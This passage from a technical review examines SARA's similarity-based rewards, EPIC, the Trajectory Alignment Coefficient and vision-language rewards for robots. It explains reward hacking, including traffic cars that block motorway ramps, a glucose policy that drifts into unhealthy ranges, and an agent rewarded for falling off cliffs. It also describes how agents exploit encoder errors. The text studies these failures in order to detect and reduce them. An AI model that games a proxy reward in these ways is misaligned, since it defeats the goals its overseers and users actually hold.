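| Fitted directly to true rewards | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Fitted to preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Adversarial imitation, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Adversarial imitation, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | under 0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

The distances predict the returns of the first four rewards well, whichever steps are used to compute them. They did about as well in a second maze with the wall in a different place. Gleave and colleagues designed Mirage to expose a weakness in the measure. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one state, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. The random policy and the expert rarely go there, so Mirage looks like the best reward in the table when the steps come from either of them. Steps from the mixture reveal the difference.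 Correlations over recorded data can also miss errors in places the data rarely covers. An offline policy that stays near the data has less opportunity to exploit such errors, but the 100-step example shows that the reward can be wrong on enough of the recorded steps to ruin a policy.

They also prove that a small distance limits the harm. Let $\pi_A^*$ and $\pi_B^*$ be the best policies for rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$, and let $G_{R_A}$ be the return under $R_A$. Then

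$$G_{R_A}(\pi_A^*) - G_{R_A}(\pi_B^*) \le \frac{16K\,\|R_A\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B),$$

where $K$ is at least 1 and grows as the test steps cover the policies' behaviour less well. The bound is loose. Two policies' returns can differ by at most roughly $2\|R_A\|_2/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound says nothing useful unless the distance is below 0.125, which requires a correlation of about 0.97. None of SARA's correlations comes near that.

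EPIC also fails to detect the problem with the hopper that falls early. The theory assumes that episodes never end, which makes subtracting a constant from every reward harmless, and the standard form deliberately removes constants. One remedy is to treat a fall as a move to a final state where the reward is always zero. Subtracting 4 from the reward only at steps before the fall is then no longer a constant shift, and EPIC can detect it if the test steps include the final state.

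Standard EPIC can't be applied directly to SARA, because it evaluates rewards on arbitrary combinations of states and actions, most of which have no history, and SARA's reward depends on the whole trajectory so far. One could average SARA's reward over the recorded histories, as IQL effectively does, and apply EPIC to the averaged reward.

### EPIC applied to a similarity reward

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, applied EPIC to a similarity reward that was not learned from preferences. They computed the reward with CLIP, a pair of encoders that places images and matching captions close together. The reward was the cosine between the latents of a camera image and a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". A simulated humanoid learned online from this reward alone.

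The kneeling task had no true reward, so Rocamonde and colleagues used human labels of whether each state in a set showed kneeling. They also show that when a reward depends only on the state reached, converting it to EPIC's standard form only subtracts a constant. The EPIC distance is then a rescaled Pearson correlation, so a correlation of 0.84 gives a distance of 0.28, and a correlation of 0.39 gives a distance of 0.55.

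Across four sizes of CLIP, larger models gave rewards steadily closer to the human labels, but the success rate was 0% for the three smaller models and 100% for the largest, with two seeds each. A closer match between rewards was a sign of progress, but it didn't show how close the match had to be for the task to succeed. SARA's correlations have the same limitation, since nobody has established how high a correlation a control task needs. CLIP rewards can also be high for failures, which an average over labelled states may conceal.

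### Ranking whole trajectories

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, from Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, compares total rewards with human judgements and needs no true reward. A person ranks some trajectories, or mixtures of possible outcomes, and the learned reward ranks the same ones by expected return. With $P$ pairs in the same order, $Q$ in opposite orders, $X_0$ tied only by the reward and $Y_0$ tied only by the person, the coefficient is

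$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

The score for how well a reward's rankings match a person's runs from −1 to 1. In one example, a car can drive safely for a return of 10, stay parked for 0 or crash for −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of safe driving and a 10% chance of crashing has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, but most people would prefer to stay parked. These four options form six pairs, and the two rankings match on the other five, so the score is five matches minus one mismatch, divided by six pairs: $(5-1)/6$, or 0.67.

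Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 people with reinforcement learning experience to choose between reward functions for a small grid world. Participants picked the one that trained better policies 93% of the time with the coefficient and 65% without it. In that world, 12 varied trajectories gave nearly the same results as 1,200. The trajectories must be varied because those from one region can't expose mistakes in another.

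*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) has since used the coefficient to compare learned rewards with environment rewards on three simulated control tasks. Across five methods, the values ranged from −0.01 to 0.88, and no method was best on all three tasks.

None of these tests involved a similarity reward, but the coefficient suits SARA better than EPIC does. It needs only the total reward for each trajectory, so it can handle rewards that depend on history. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) states it for human choices between pairs of trajectories, the form of label SARA already uses. Researchers could hold back some labelled pairs, add up SARA's rewards over each segment and check whether the totals agree with the labellers' choices. This would test the link between summed rewards and preferences, which SARA's training leaves out, without assuming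 that the environment reward reflects what people want.

Comparing segments of equal length would still miss the problem with constants, since subtracting 4 from every step lowers every total by the same amount. Comparing full episodes would reveal it, because the hopper that falls after 10 steps would move to the top of the ranking. Segments also start in different states, and Muslimani and colleagues prove that shaping is guaranteed to leave the ranking unchanged only when the compared trajectories have the same distribution of starting states.

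*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) prefers the coefficient to policy returns because the coefficient covers how a reward ranks all the trajectories, not just the highest-ranked ones. But the highest-ranked trajectories matter most when a policy optimises the reward. If the 100 steps in the earlier example were whole trajectories, the coefficient would be 0.78 even though the five with the highest learned reward are worthless.

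### When optimisation breaks the correlation

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use this problem to define reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on a stand-in for the true reward but badly on the true reward. The stand-in counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward, with correlation $r$, over the steps taken by some base policy. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

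In one simulation, a few self-driving cars helped to regulate traffic, with the true aim of shortening everyone's journey time. Average speed was a reasonable proxy, since traffic usually moves faster when journeys are short. But the cars optimised for average speed blocked the motorway entrances, so traffic already on the motorway sped up while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

In all five environments that Laidlaw and colleagues tested, the proxy reward correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but training on the proxy without restraint lowered the true reward.

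| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no restraint | Proxy, best restraint tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model responses | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

The restraint was a penalty for moving away from the base policy. Let $g$ be the new policy's gain over the base policy in average true reward per step, and $\tilde g$ its gain in average proxy reward. Later steps count for less, and each gain is divided by the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy. If the new policy visits only states and actions that the base policy also visits,

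$$g \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The quantity $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two policies distribute their visits. It is the ratio of the new policy's visit frequency to the base policy's, averaged over the new policy's steps, minus 1.

In the 100-step example, a policy that always chooses the five misleading steps visits them 20 times as often as before, so $\chi^2 = 19$. The proxy rises by 1.82 standard deviations, but the penalty is 2.60, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement. A policy that chooses evenly among the 45 good steps raises the proxy by only 0.89, but the penalty is 0.66, so the true reward is certain to improve. Subtracting the penalty from the proxy therefore changes the preferred policy from the first to the second.

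The correlations in SARA's table are approximately measurements of $r$, with the recorded behaviour as the base policy. At a correlation of 0.84 the penalty is $0.54\sqrt{\chi^2}$, and at 0.39 it is $0.92\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so a weakly correlated reward justifies departing much less from the data. The theorem doesn't apply when the correlation is zero or below, as it is in many of PT's results.

IQL provides some restraint against reward hacking because it imitates recorded actions. But Laidlaw and colleagues show that keeping a policy's actions close to those of a base policy does not always prevent it. In their glucose simulation, a policy that tended to give slightly less insulin than the base policy drove the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range, because the small differences added up. Their experiments all used online learning, and none used a similarity reward as the proxy. They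 leave open whether offline algorithms can prevent reward hacking.

Rajaram and colleagues measured correlations only on the recorded data, so their table doesn't show whether SARA's correlations persist once a policy optimises the similarity reward. Checking this would take little extra work, because they already run each policy in the simulator to measure its return, and the frozen encoder could score the same episodes. But the correlation might fall simply because a trained policy's steps are more alike than the recorded ones, so a better check would be to track the average similarity and the average true reward during training. If similarity kept rising while the true reward fell, the policy would be exploiting the encoder's mistakes.

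## Where similarity rewards mislead

A correlation averages over every kind of mistake, so it can't show how a similarity reward goes wrong or how to fix it. Most of the failures described here for SARA are predictions based on how the method works, because nobody has tested for them. The most serious is a high reward for bad behaviour that the encoder has never seen. Researchers have observed this failure, but only in rewards from a different kind of encoder.

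### Several good styles

A single preferred latent works best when there is one good way to do the task. Suppose half the preferred segments show a fast gait with latent (1, 0) and the other half a slow gait with latent (0, 1). If the preferred latent is their average, each gait's similarity to it is $\cos 45°$, or about 0.71. A gait whose latent lies halfway between the two has a similarity of 1, even if no labeller preferred it.

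This problem is worse for the rarer style when the preferred segments are split unevenly between styles. If 80% of them are fast, the average points along (0.8, 0.2). The fast gait then gets a reward of 0.97 and the slow one 0.24, so a mediocre fast gait could easily get a higher reward than an excellent slow one.

SARA trains its encoder, which may learn to give fast and slow gaits the same latent and so solve the problem. But the loss does little to encourage this, because it compares random halves of the preferred set, and each half contains roughly the same mix of the two gaits. The latents of the two halves can therefore match almost perfectly even if fast and slow gaits have very different latents.

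Rajaram and colleagues suggest training with separate categories, such as preferred-fast, preferred-slow and non-preferred. They haven't tested this, and it would need new datasets in which people label style as well as quality.

The reward would also need to change. With three categories, a contrastive loss ideally places them at the corners of an equilateral triangle, 120 degrees apart. A slow gait would then have a similarity of −0.5 to the preferred-fast latent, the same as a bad gait. That suits a user who only wants speed. For a user who likes both styles, the reward could be the higher of the similarities to the preferred-fast and preferred-slow latents. Each style would then get a reward of 1, and a blend halfway between them would get 0.5.

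### Biases that labellers share

Labellers' independent mistakes mostly cancel out in a large set of comparisons, but a bias they share does not. Suppose labellers judge 70% of comparisons by the quality of the gait and 30% by the length of the stride, which is irrelevant to the task and unrelated to quality. The better gait wins 85% of comparisons, because it also wins half of those judged by stride. Likewise, the longer stride wins 65%.

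If the other 30% of judgements were coin flips instead, the error rate would still be 15%, but the longer stride would win only 50% of the time. More labels would then bring the average stride of the two sets closer together, whereas with the shared bias they only reinforce the encoder's association of long strides with good behaviour.

A Bradley-Terry model would learn the same bias, so the bias is no reason to prefer it to SARA. Filtering out surprising labels could help in this example, because the labels favour quality in 70% of the comparisons where quality and stride conflict. If most of those labels favoured stride, the filter would tend to remove the correct ones instead.

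No experiment has tested SARA with biased labels. The closest evidence is that human labels contradicted the environment reward on most of the pen-human pairs. Independent errors would cause contradictions on at most half the pairs on average, so the labellers may have shared a preference, but with at most 100 pairs the result could also be due to chance.

Researchers can best find a shared bias by suspecting it in advance and testing for it. For example, they could show labellers pairs of equally good behaviours that differ in stride length, and check whether they choose the longer stride more than half the time. Adding labellers helps only if the new ones don't share the bias.

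### Shortcuts

Even correct labels don't include the reason one set is better than the other, so an encoder can lower its training loss by using any feature that separates the two sets, whether or not that feature matters to the labellers.

The reward depends on the non-preferred examples as well as the preferred ones. Suppose the preferred hoppers are fast and steady. If the non-preferred hoppers are slow and steady, the encoder can separate the sets by speed alone, and a fast hopper that is about to fall may earn a high reward. If the non-preferred hoppers are fast and unsteady, the encoder has to use steadiness and may ignore speed. Leaving the non-preferred latent out of the reward formula doesn't remove this dependence, because the non-preferred set has already shaped the encoder.

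Labelled pairs give some protection against rewarding irrelevant features. When researchers draw both segments at random from the same recordings, features such as the starting position should be about equally common among preferred and rejected segments. This protection disappears when a person picks good examples from one source and bad examples from another, which SARA also allows. In the Reacher experiment, SARA did not pick up an irrelevant difference of this kind, as the arm still went to a target that appeared only in the non-preferred set.

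Tian and colleagues argue that the usual ways of adapting a pretrained image encoder to a robot make such spurious correlations worse. These methods train the encoder on a substitute task, such as predicting what happens next, which gives it no information about what the user cares about. They propose training the representation on preferences instead, and RAPL's success with this approach supports their argument. But training on preferences can't remove a shortcut that separates preferred from rejected behaviour just as accurately as the features the user cares about.

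One could test SARA by training two encoders with the same preferred set but different non-preferred sets, then comparing their rewards on the same recordings. Large differences would show where the reward depends on the choice of non-preferred examples.

### A ceiling on improvement

A similarity reward is highest when behaviour matches the preferred examples, so it doesn't encourage doing better than them. Suppose the preferred hoppers run at about 3 metres per second and another learns to run steadily at 4. If the extra speed only lengthens its latent vector, the cosine similarity, and therefore the reward, stays the same. If the extra speed changes the vector's direction, the reward may fall. A Bradley-Terry reward has no fixed maximum, so it can keep rising with speed, but it may also rise for behaviour nobody would want.

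The limit applies to single steps more than to whole episodes. Most preferred segments are ordinary, and a policy that sustains the best of them for 1,000 steps can outperform every recording. IQL also has to stay near its data, so it couldn't go far beyond the examples even with a perfect reward. This limit should matter more in online training, where the agent can discover better behaviour.

Discarding the pairings lowers the ceiling further because it obscures small differences in quality. If every winner were 1 point better than its opponent, and the quality of pairs varied with a standard deviation of 4 points, comparing the two members of a pair by quality would identify the winner every time. Without the pairing, a segment's quality would correctly predict whether it won in only about 55% of cases, since many losers from good pairs would be better than winners from bad ones.

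This should hurt most when the labels are accurate and many of the segments are good. SARA's weakest result with the original labels fits this prediction, since it came on hopper medium-expert, where SARA scored below both PT and DPPO. Rajaram and colleagues present this as a trade-off in which SARA performs somewhat worse on high-quality data but more consistently on poor data.

But one dataset is weak evidence for a ceiling. SARA's scores there varied widely, and IQL scored about the same with the true reward, so IQL may be the cause of the low score. On walker2d medium-expert, the four methods barely differed.

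When 20% of the labels were wrong, replacing SARA's set encoding with a Bradley-Terry model lowered the score by about 19 points on both walker2d medium-replay and hopper medium-replay. On the two medium-expert datasets, the replacement changed the score by no more than five points at any error rate tested. The set encoding therefore seems to help mainly on mixed data. Rajaram and colleagues didn't report this ablation with the original labels, where keeping the pairs should help most.

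A possible remedy is to add a second loss, as OPPO does, that requires each winner to be closer to the preferred latent than its opponent is. This would restore the fine distinctions, but also some of the sensitivity to wrong labels that SARA was designed to avoid.

### Unfamiliar behaviour

An encoder maps any input to a vector, however different the input is from the training data, and every nonzero vector has a cosine with the preferred latent. SARA therefore cannot flag a trajectory that resembles neither the preferred nor the non-preferred set. If training has pushed the two sets to opposite points, the encoder may map most unfamiliar inputs near one of them, and little ensures that it is the correct one.

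The best evidence for this comes from using CLIP and other vision-language models to reward a camera image for its cosine similarity to a sentence about the task.

Rocamonde and colleagues had the most success with this reward. Their simulated humanoid learned five of eight poses with a 100% success rate, including kneeling and doing the splits. It succeeded at "hands on hips" 64% of the time, and never managed to cross its arms or stand on one leg. They suspect that standing on one leg may be physically impossible for a robot with round feet. Hands on hips and crossed arms both look much like ordinary standing, and CLIP may be unable to tell the difference.

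The kneeling result also depended on how realistic the images looked. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the success rate was 36%. More realistic colours raised it to 91%, and a better camera angle raised it to 100%. The robot and task stayed the same, so the low score came from the encoder's difficulty with unfamiliar images.

Results on robot-arm tasks are much worse. In *FuRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained agents on ten MetaWorld tasks with five random seeds each. Agents given only the similarity reward never succeeded. Agents given only a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise succeeded 37% of the time. Adding a similarity reward from LIV, a vision-language model designed for robots, lowered this to 28%, while adding one from CLIP left it almost unchanged at 38%.

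When the task was to close a window, the arm moved its gripper close to the window but never touched the handle. When the task was to open a door, the gripper went to where it would be after opening the door, without pulling the handle on the way. Both final positions look a lot like success, and the encoder did not capture the small difference between them and actual success.

### Tests with deliberate mistakes

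Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tested for false positives by giving the encoders behaviour that clearly didn't match the instruction. They played recordings backwards and added "do not" to instructions. They also joined two recordings and their two instructions, then swapped the two halves of either the joined recording or the joined instruction, or removed one half. The similarity scores should have dropped sharply but stayed high.

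Agents then trained online in three games with sparse rewards. One similarity reward used only the current frame, while the other used recent changes in the agent's behaviour. For comparison, a novelty bonus rewarded the agent for seeing new things and used no instructions. Higher scores are better.

| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
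| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity, current frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity, recent changes | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Current frame, with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Current frame, with BiMI and novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

Agents did worse with either similarity reward than with no extra reward in all three games, although the difference was tiny for the recent-changes reward in Montezuma's Revenge. In that game, the agent was supposed to collect a key and leave the room, but it was also rewarded for falling off cliffs.

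Huang and colleagues argue that false positives do more harm than false negatives, where good behaviour goes unrewarded. A missed reward leaves the agent to keep exploring, while a false one encourages it to stop. In a further experiment, they started from a perfect reward and either removed some of the correct rewards or added small false ones around the map. Adding false rewards did more harm than removing correct ones. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because the amount removed was measured as a percentage of the correct rewards and the amount added as a percentage of the whole map.

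Their remedy, BiMI, replaces the continuous similarity with a cautious yes-or-no reward:

$$r = \max\left(\mathbb{1}[\text{similarity} \ge \hat q] - p,\; 0\right).$$

The threshold $\hat q$ comes from the similarity scores of recordings that match their instructions. The agent can earn the reward only once per instruction. The term $p$ is how often the previous policy's behaviour passed the threshold, so the reward is small for an instruction that the encoder matches to whatever the agent does.

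BiMI tripled the current-frame agent's score in Minigrid but lowered it in Crafter. Even with the novelty bonus added, the Crafter score was well below the score with the bonus alone. BiMI would also be hard to use for a hopper, which has to keep running and never completes an instruction. A threshold might still help SARA by giving no reward to behaviour that is only vaguely similar to the preferred set.

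### Encoders trained on preferences

These results don't show how often SARA makes such mistakes, because its encoder differs from CLIP in several ways. CLIP learned from captioned pictures, most of which look nothing like a simulated robot. SARA's encoder learns from the states and actions of the robot it will score, or one like it, and its target is computed from real behaviour instead of from a sentence. Its training data also includes bad behaviour from the same task. But it learns from a few hundred segments, and those segments cover much less of what a robot could do.

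The difference between photographs and simulators can't fully explain the errors, since Huang and colleagues had already fine-tuned the encoders on expert play from the games. Expert play contains few beginners' mistakes, which may be why the encoders were so inaccurate on them.

Training on both good and bad behaviour helps a lot. Fu and colleagues kept the pretrained encoders fixed and added two small networks that adjust their latents. For an image $o^+$ from a successful attempt and an image $o^-$ from a failed one, the training loss is

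$$\ell = \max\left(0,\; r(o^-) - r(o^+) + \delta\right).$$

The loss is zero once the successful image's reward is at least $\delta$ higher than the failed one's. The same loss also trains the networks to give later images in a successful attempt higher rewards than earlier ones.

This works only after the agent has succeeded at least once, so a second agent, trained on the task reward alone, took turns controlling the arm until there were enough successes. Taking turns raised the average success rate from 28% to 54%, and adjusting the latents raised it to 76%.

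*Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) instead uses preferences to adapt the encoder, which is closer to SARA. Its method, ROVED, adds up the cosine rewards over each of two segments and labels the one with the higher total as better. It sends some of the most uncertain pairs to a more reliable labeller. Both kinds of label train a reward model, and the more reliable ones also train two small networks on top of the encoder.

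On eight MetaWorld tasks, agents trained only on the similarity rewards again almost never succeeded. ROVED matched an ordinary preference method while using 50% to 80% fewer reliable labels. An encoder adapted to one task, such as opening a door, also helped with a related one, such as opening a drawer.

In two of ROVED's ablations, the success rate rose at first and then fell. In one, Ghosh and colleagues left the encoder unadapted. In the other, they trained it on preferences alone, without an extra task of predicting which action led from one image to the next. According to them, the reliable labels describe the clumsy behaviour of an early policy, so the encoder is inaccurate once the policy improves. SARA's encoder stays frozen after training, so it could have the same problem if an online agent came to behave very differently from the labelled segments.

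Tian and colleagues object to training on dynamics tasks in place of human feedback. ROVED uses both, so the action-prediction result does not contradict their criticism.

### Why online training exposes more errors

In offline training, SARA computes rewards only for recorded steps. The encoder might give a high reward to some strange behaviour that isn't in the recordings, but IQL never trains on that reward, so it can't push the policy towards that behaviour. Errors in the rewards for recorded steps can still mislead training.

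An online agent tries new behaviour and keeps whatever earns the most, so it tends to find the encoder's largest mistakes. Suppose the similarity has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the agent tries ten equally good behaviours and keeps the one with the highest reward, that reward will be about 0.15 too high on average. If it tries 10,000, it will be about 0.39 too high.

An agent that overestimates an action's value can usually correct the estimate by trying the action and getting less reward than expected. It can't correct a mistaken reward this way, because the encoder gives the behaviour the same high score each time. Fu and colleagues avoid this problem by using each new failure to retrain the reward.

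There is some evidence that the same kind of reward is less harmful offline. In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained IQL on CLIP similarity rewards for four MetaWorld tasks. The policies succeeded 59.5% of the time on average, compared with 51.9% for plain imitation. Policies trained on RoboCLIP, a related similarity reward, succeeded 50% of the time. With CLIP's reward, the policies succeeded at opening a door 66% of the time and a drawer 63% of the time, while the online agents of Fu and colleagues, trained on similarity alone, never succeeded at either task.

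The two experiments aren't directly comparable. About half the episodes in the offline datasets were already successful, so a policy could do fairly well just by copying them. Luu and colleagues also didn't train IQL on a constant reward, so the gain over imitation may not come from the similarity scores. Their results suggest that staying near good data limits the damage from a poor similarity reward, but they are weaker evidence about whether the reward itself was useful.

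Online training doesn't always expose serious errors either. Rocamonde and colleagues trained a humanoid online, and the tasks it learned successfully were poses that are easy to recognise in a single image. They left for future work how well such rewards remain reliable under stronger optimisation. SARA's only online test is the Reacher experiment, where the task reward also guided the arm.

As a quick first check, researchers could repeat Huang and colleagues' tests on SARA's encoder. They could play preferred segments backwards, shuffle their actions or add a fall at the end, and see whether the similarity drops. If it stays high, online training with that reward would be risky.

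### Can similarity scores rank behaviour consistently?

Preferences are transitive if someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Rajaram and colleagues list as a limitation that SARA, unlike the Bradley-Terry model, doesn't guarantee transitive preferences. They argue that human preferences aren't always transitive, citing Kenneth May (1954) and Amos Tversky (1969). They add that other researchers see the Bradley-Terry model's transitivity as a weakness.

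Contrary to the stated limitation, SARA's rankings are transitive once the encoder and the preferred latent are fixed. SARA gives each trajectory a single score, so if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A also scores higher than C. Adding up the scores over a segment also produces a transitive ranking. Retraining with another seed could change the ranking, but the new one would still be transitive.

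The reply doesn't help SARA, which can't represent intransitive preferences either. Such preferences can arise when people weigh several qualities. Suppose three gaits rank A > B > C for speed, B > C > A for steadiness and C > A > B for energy efficiency. A labeller who picks the gait that is better on two of the three qualities will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

If each of these pairs appears once in the data, every gait wins once and loses once. SARA puts all three in both sets, so the labels give it no basis for ranking them. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same total reward. To represent the cycle, a model would have to predict the winner from both segments together, without first scoring each one.

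SARA's ranking may disagree with the preference labels even when the labels are perfectly consistent, because a summary of the preferred examples can be closer to a rejected example than to the one preferred over it. The Bradley-Terry loss penalises such a reversal directly, but with SARA it can go unnoticed unless someone checks the scores against the original pairs.
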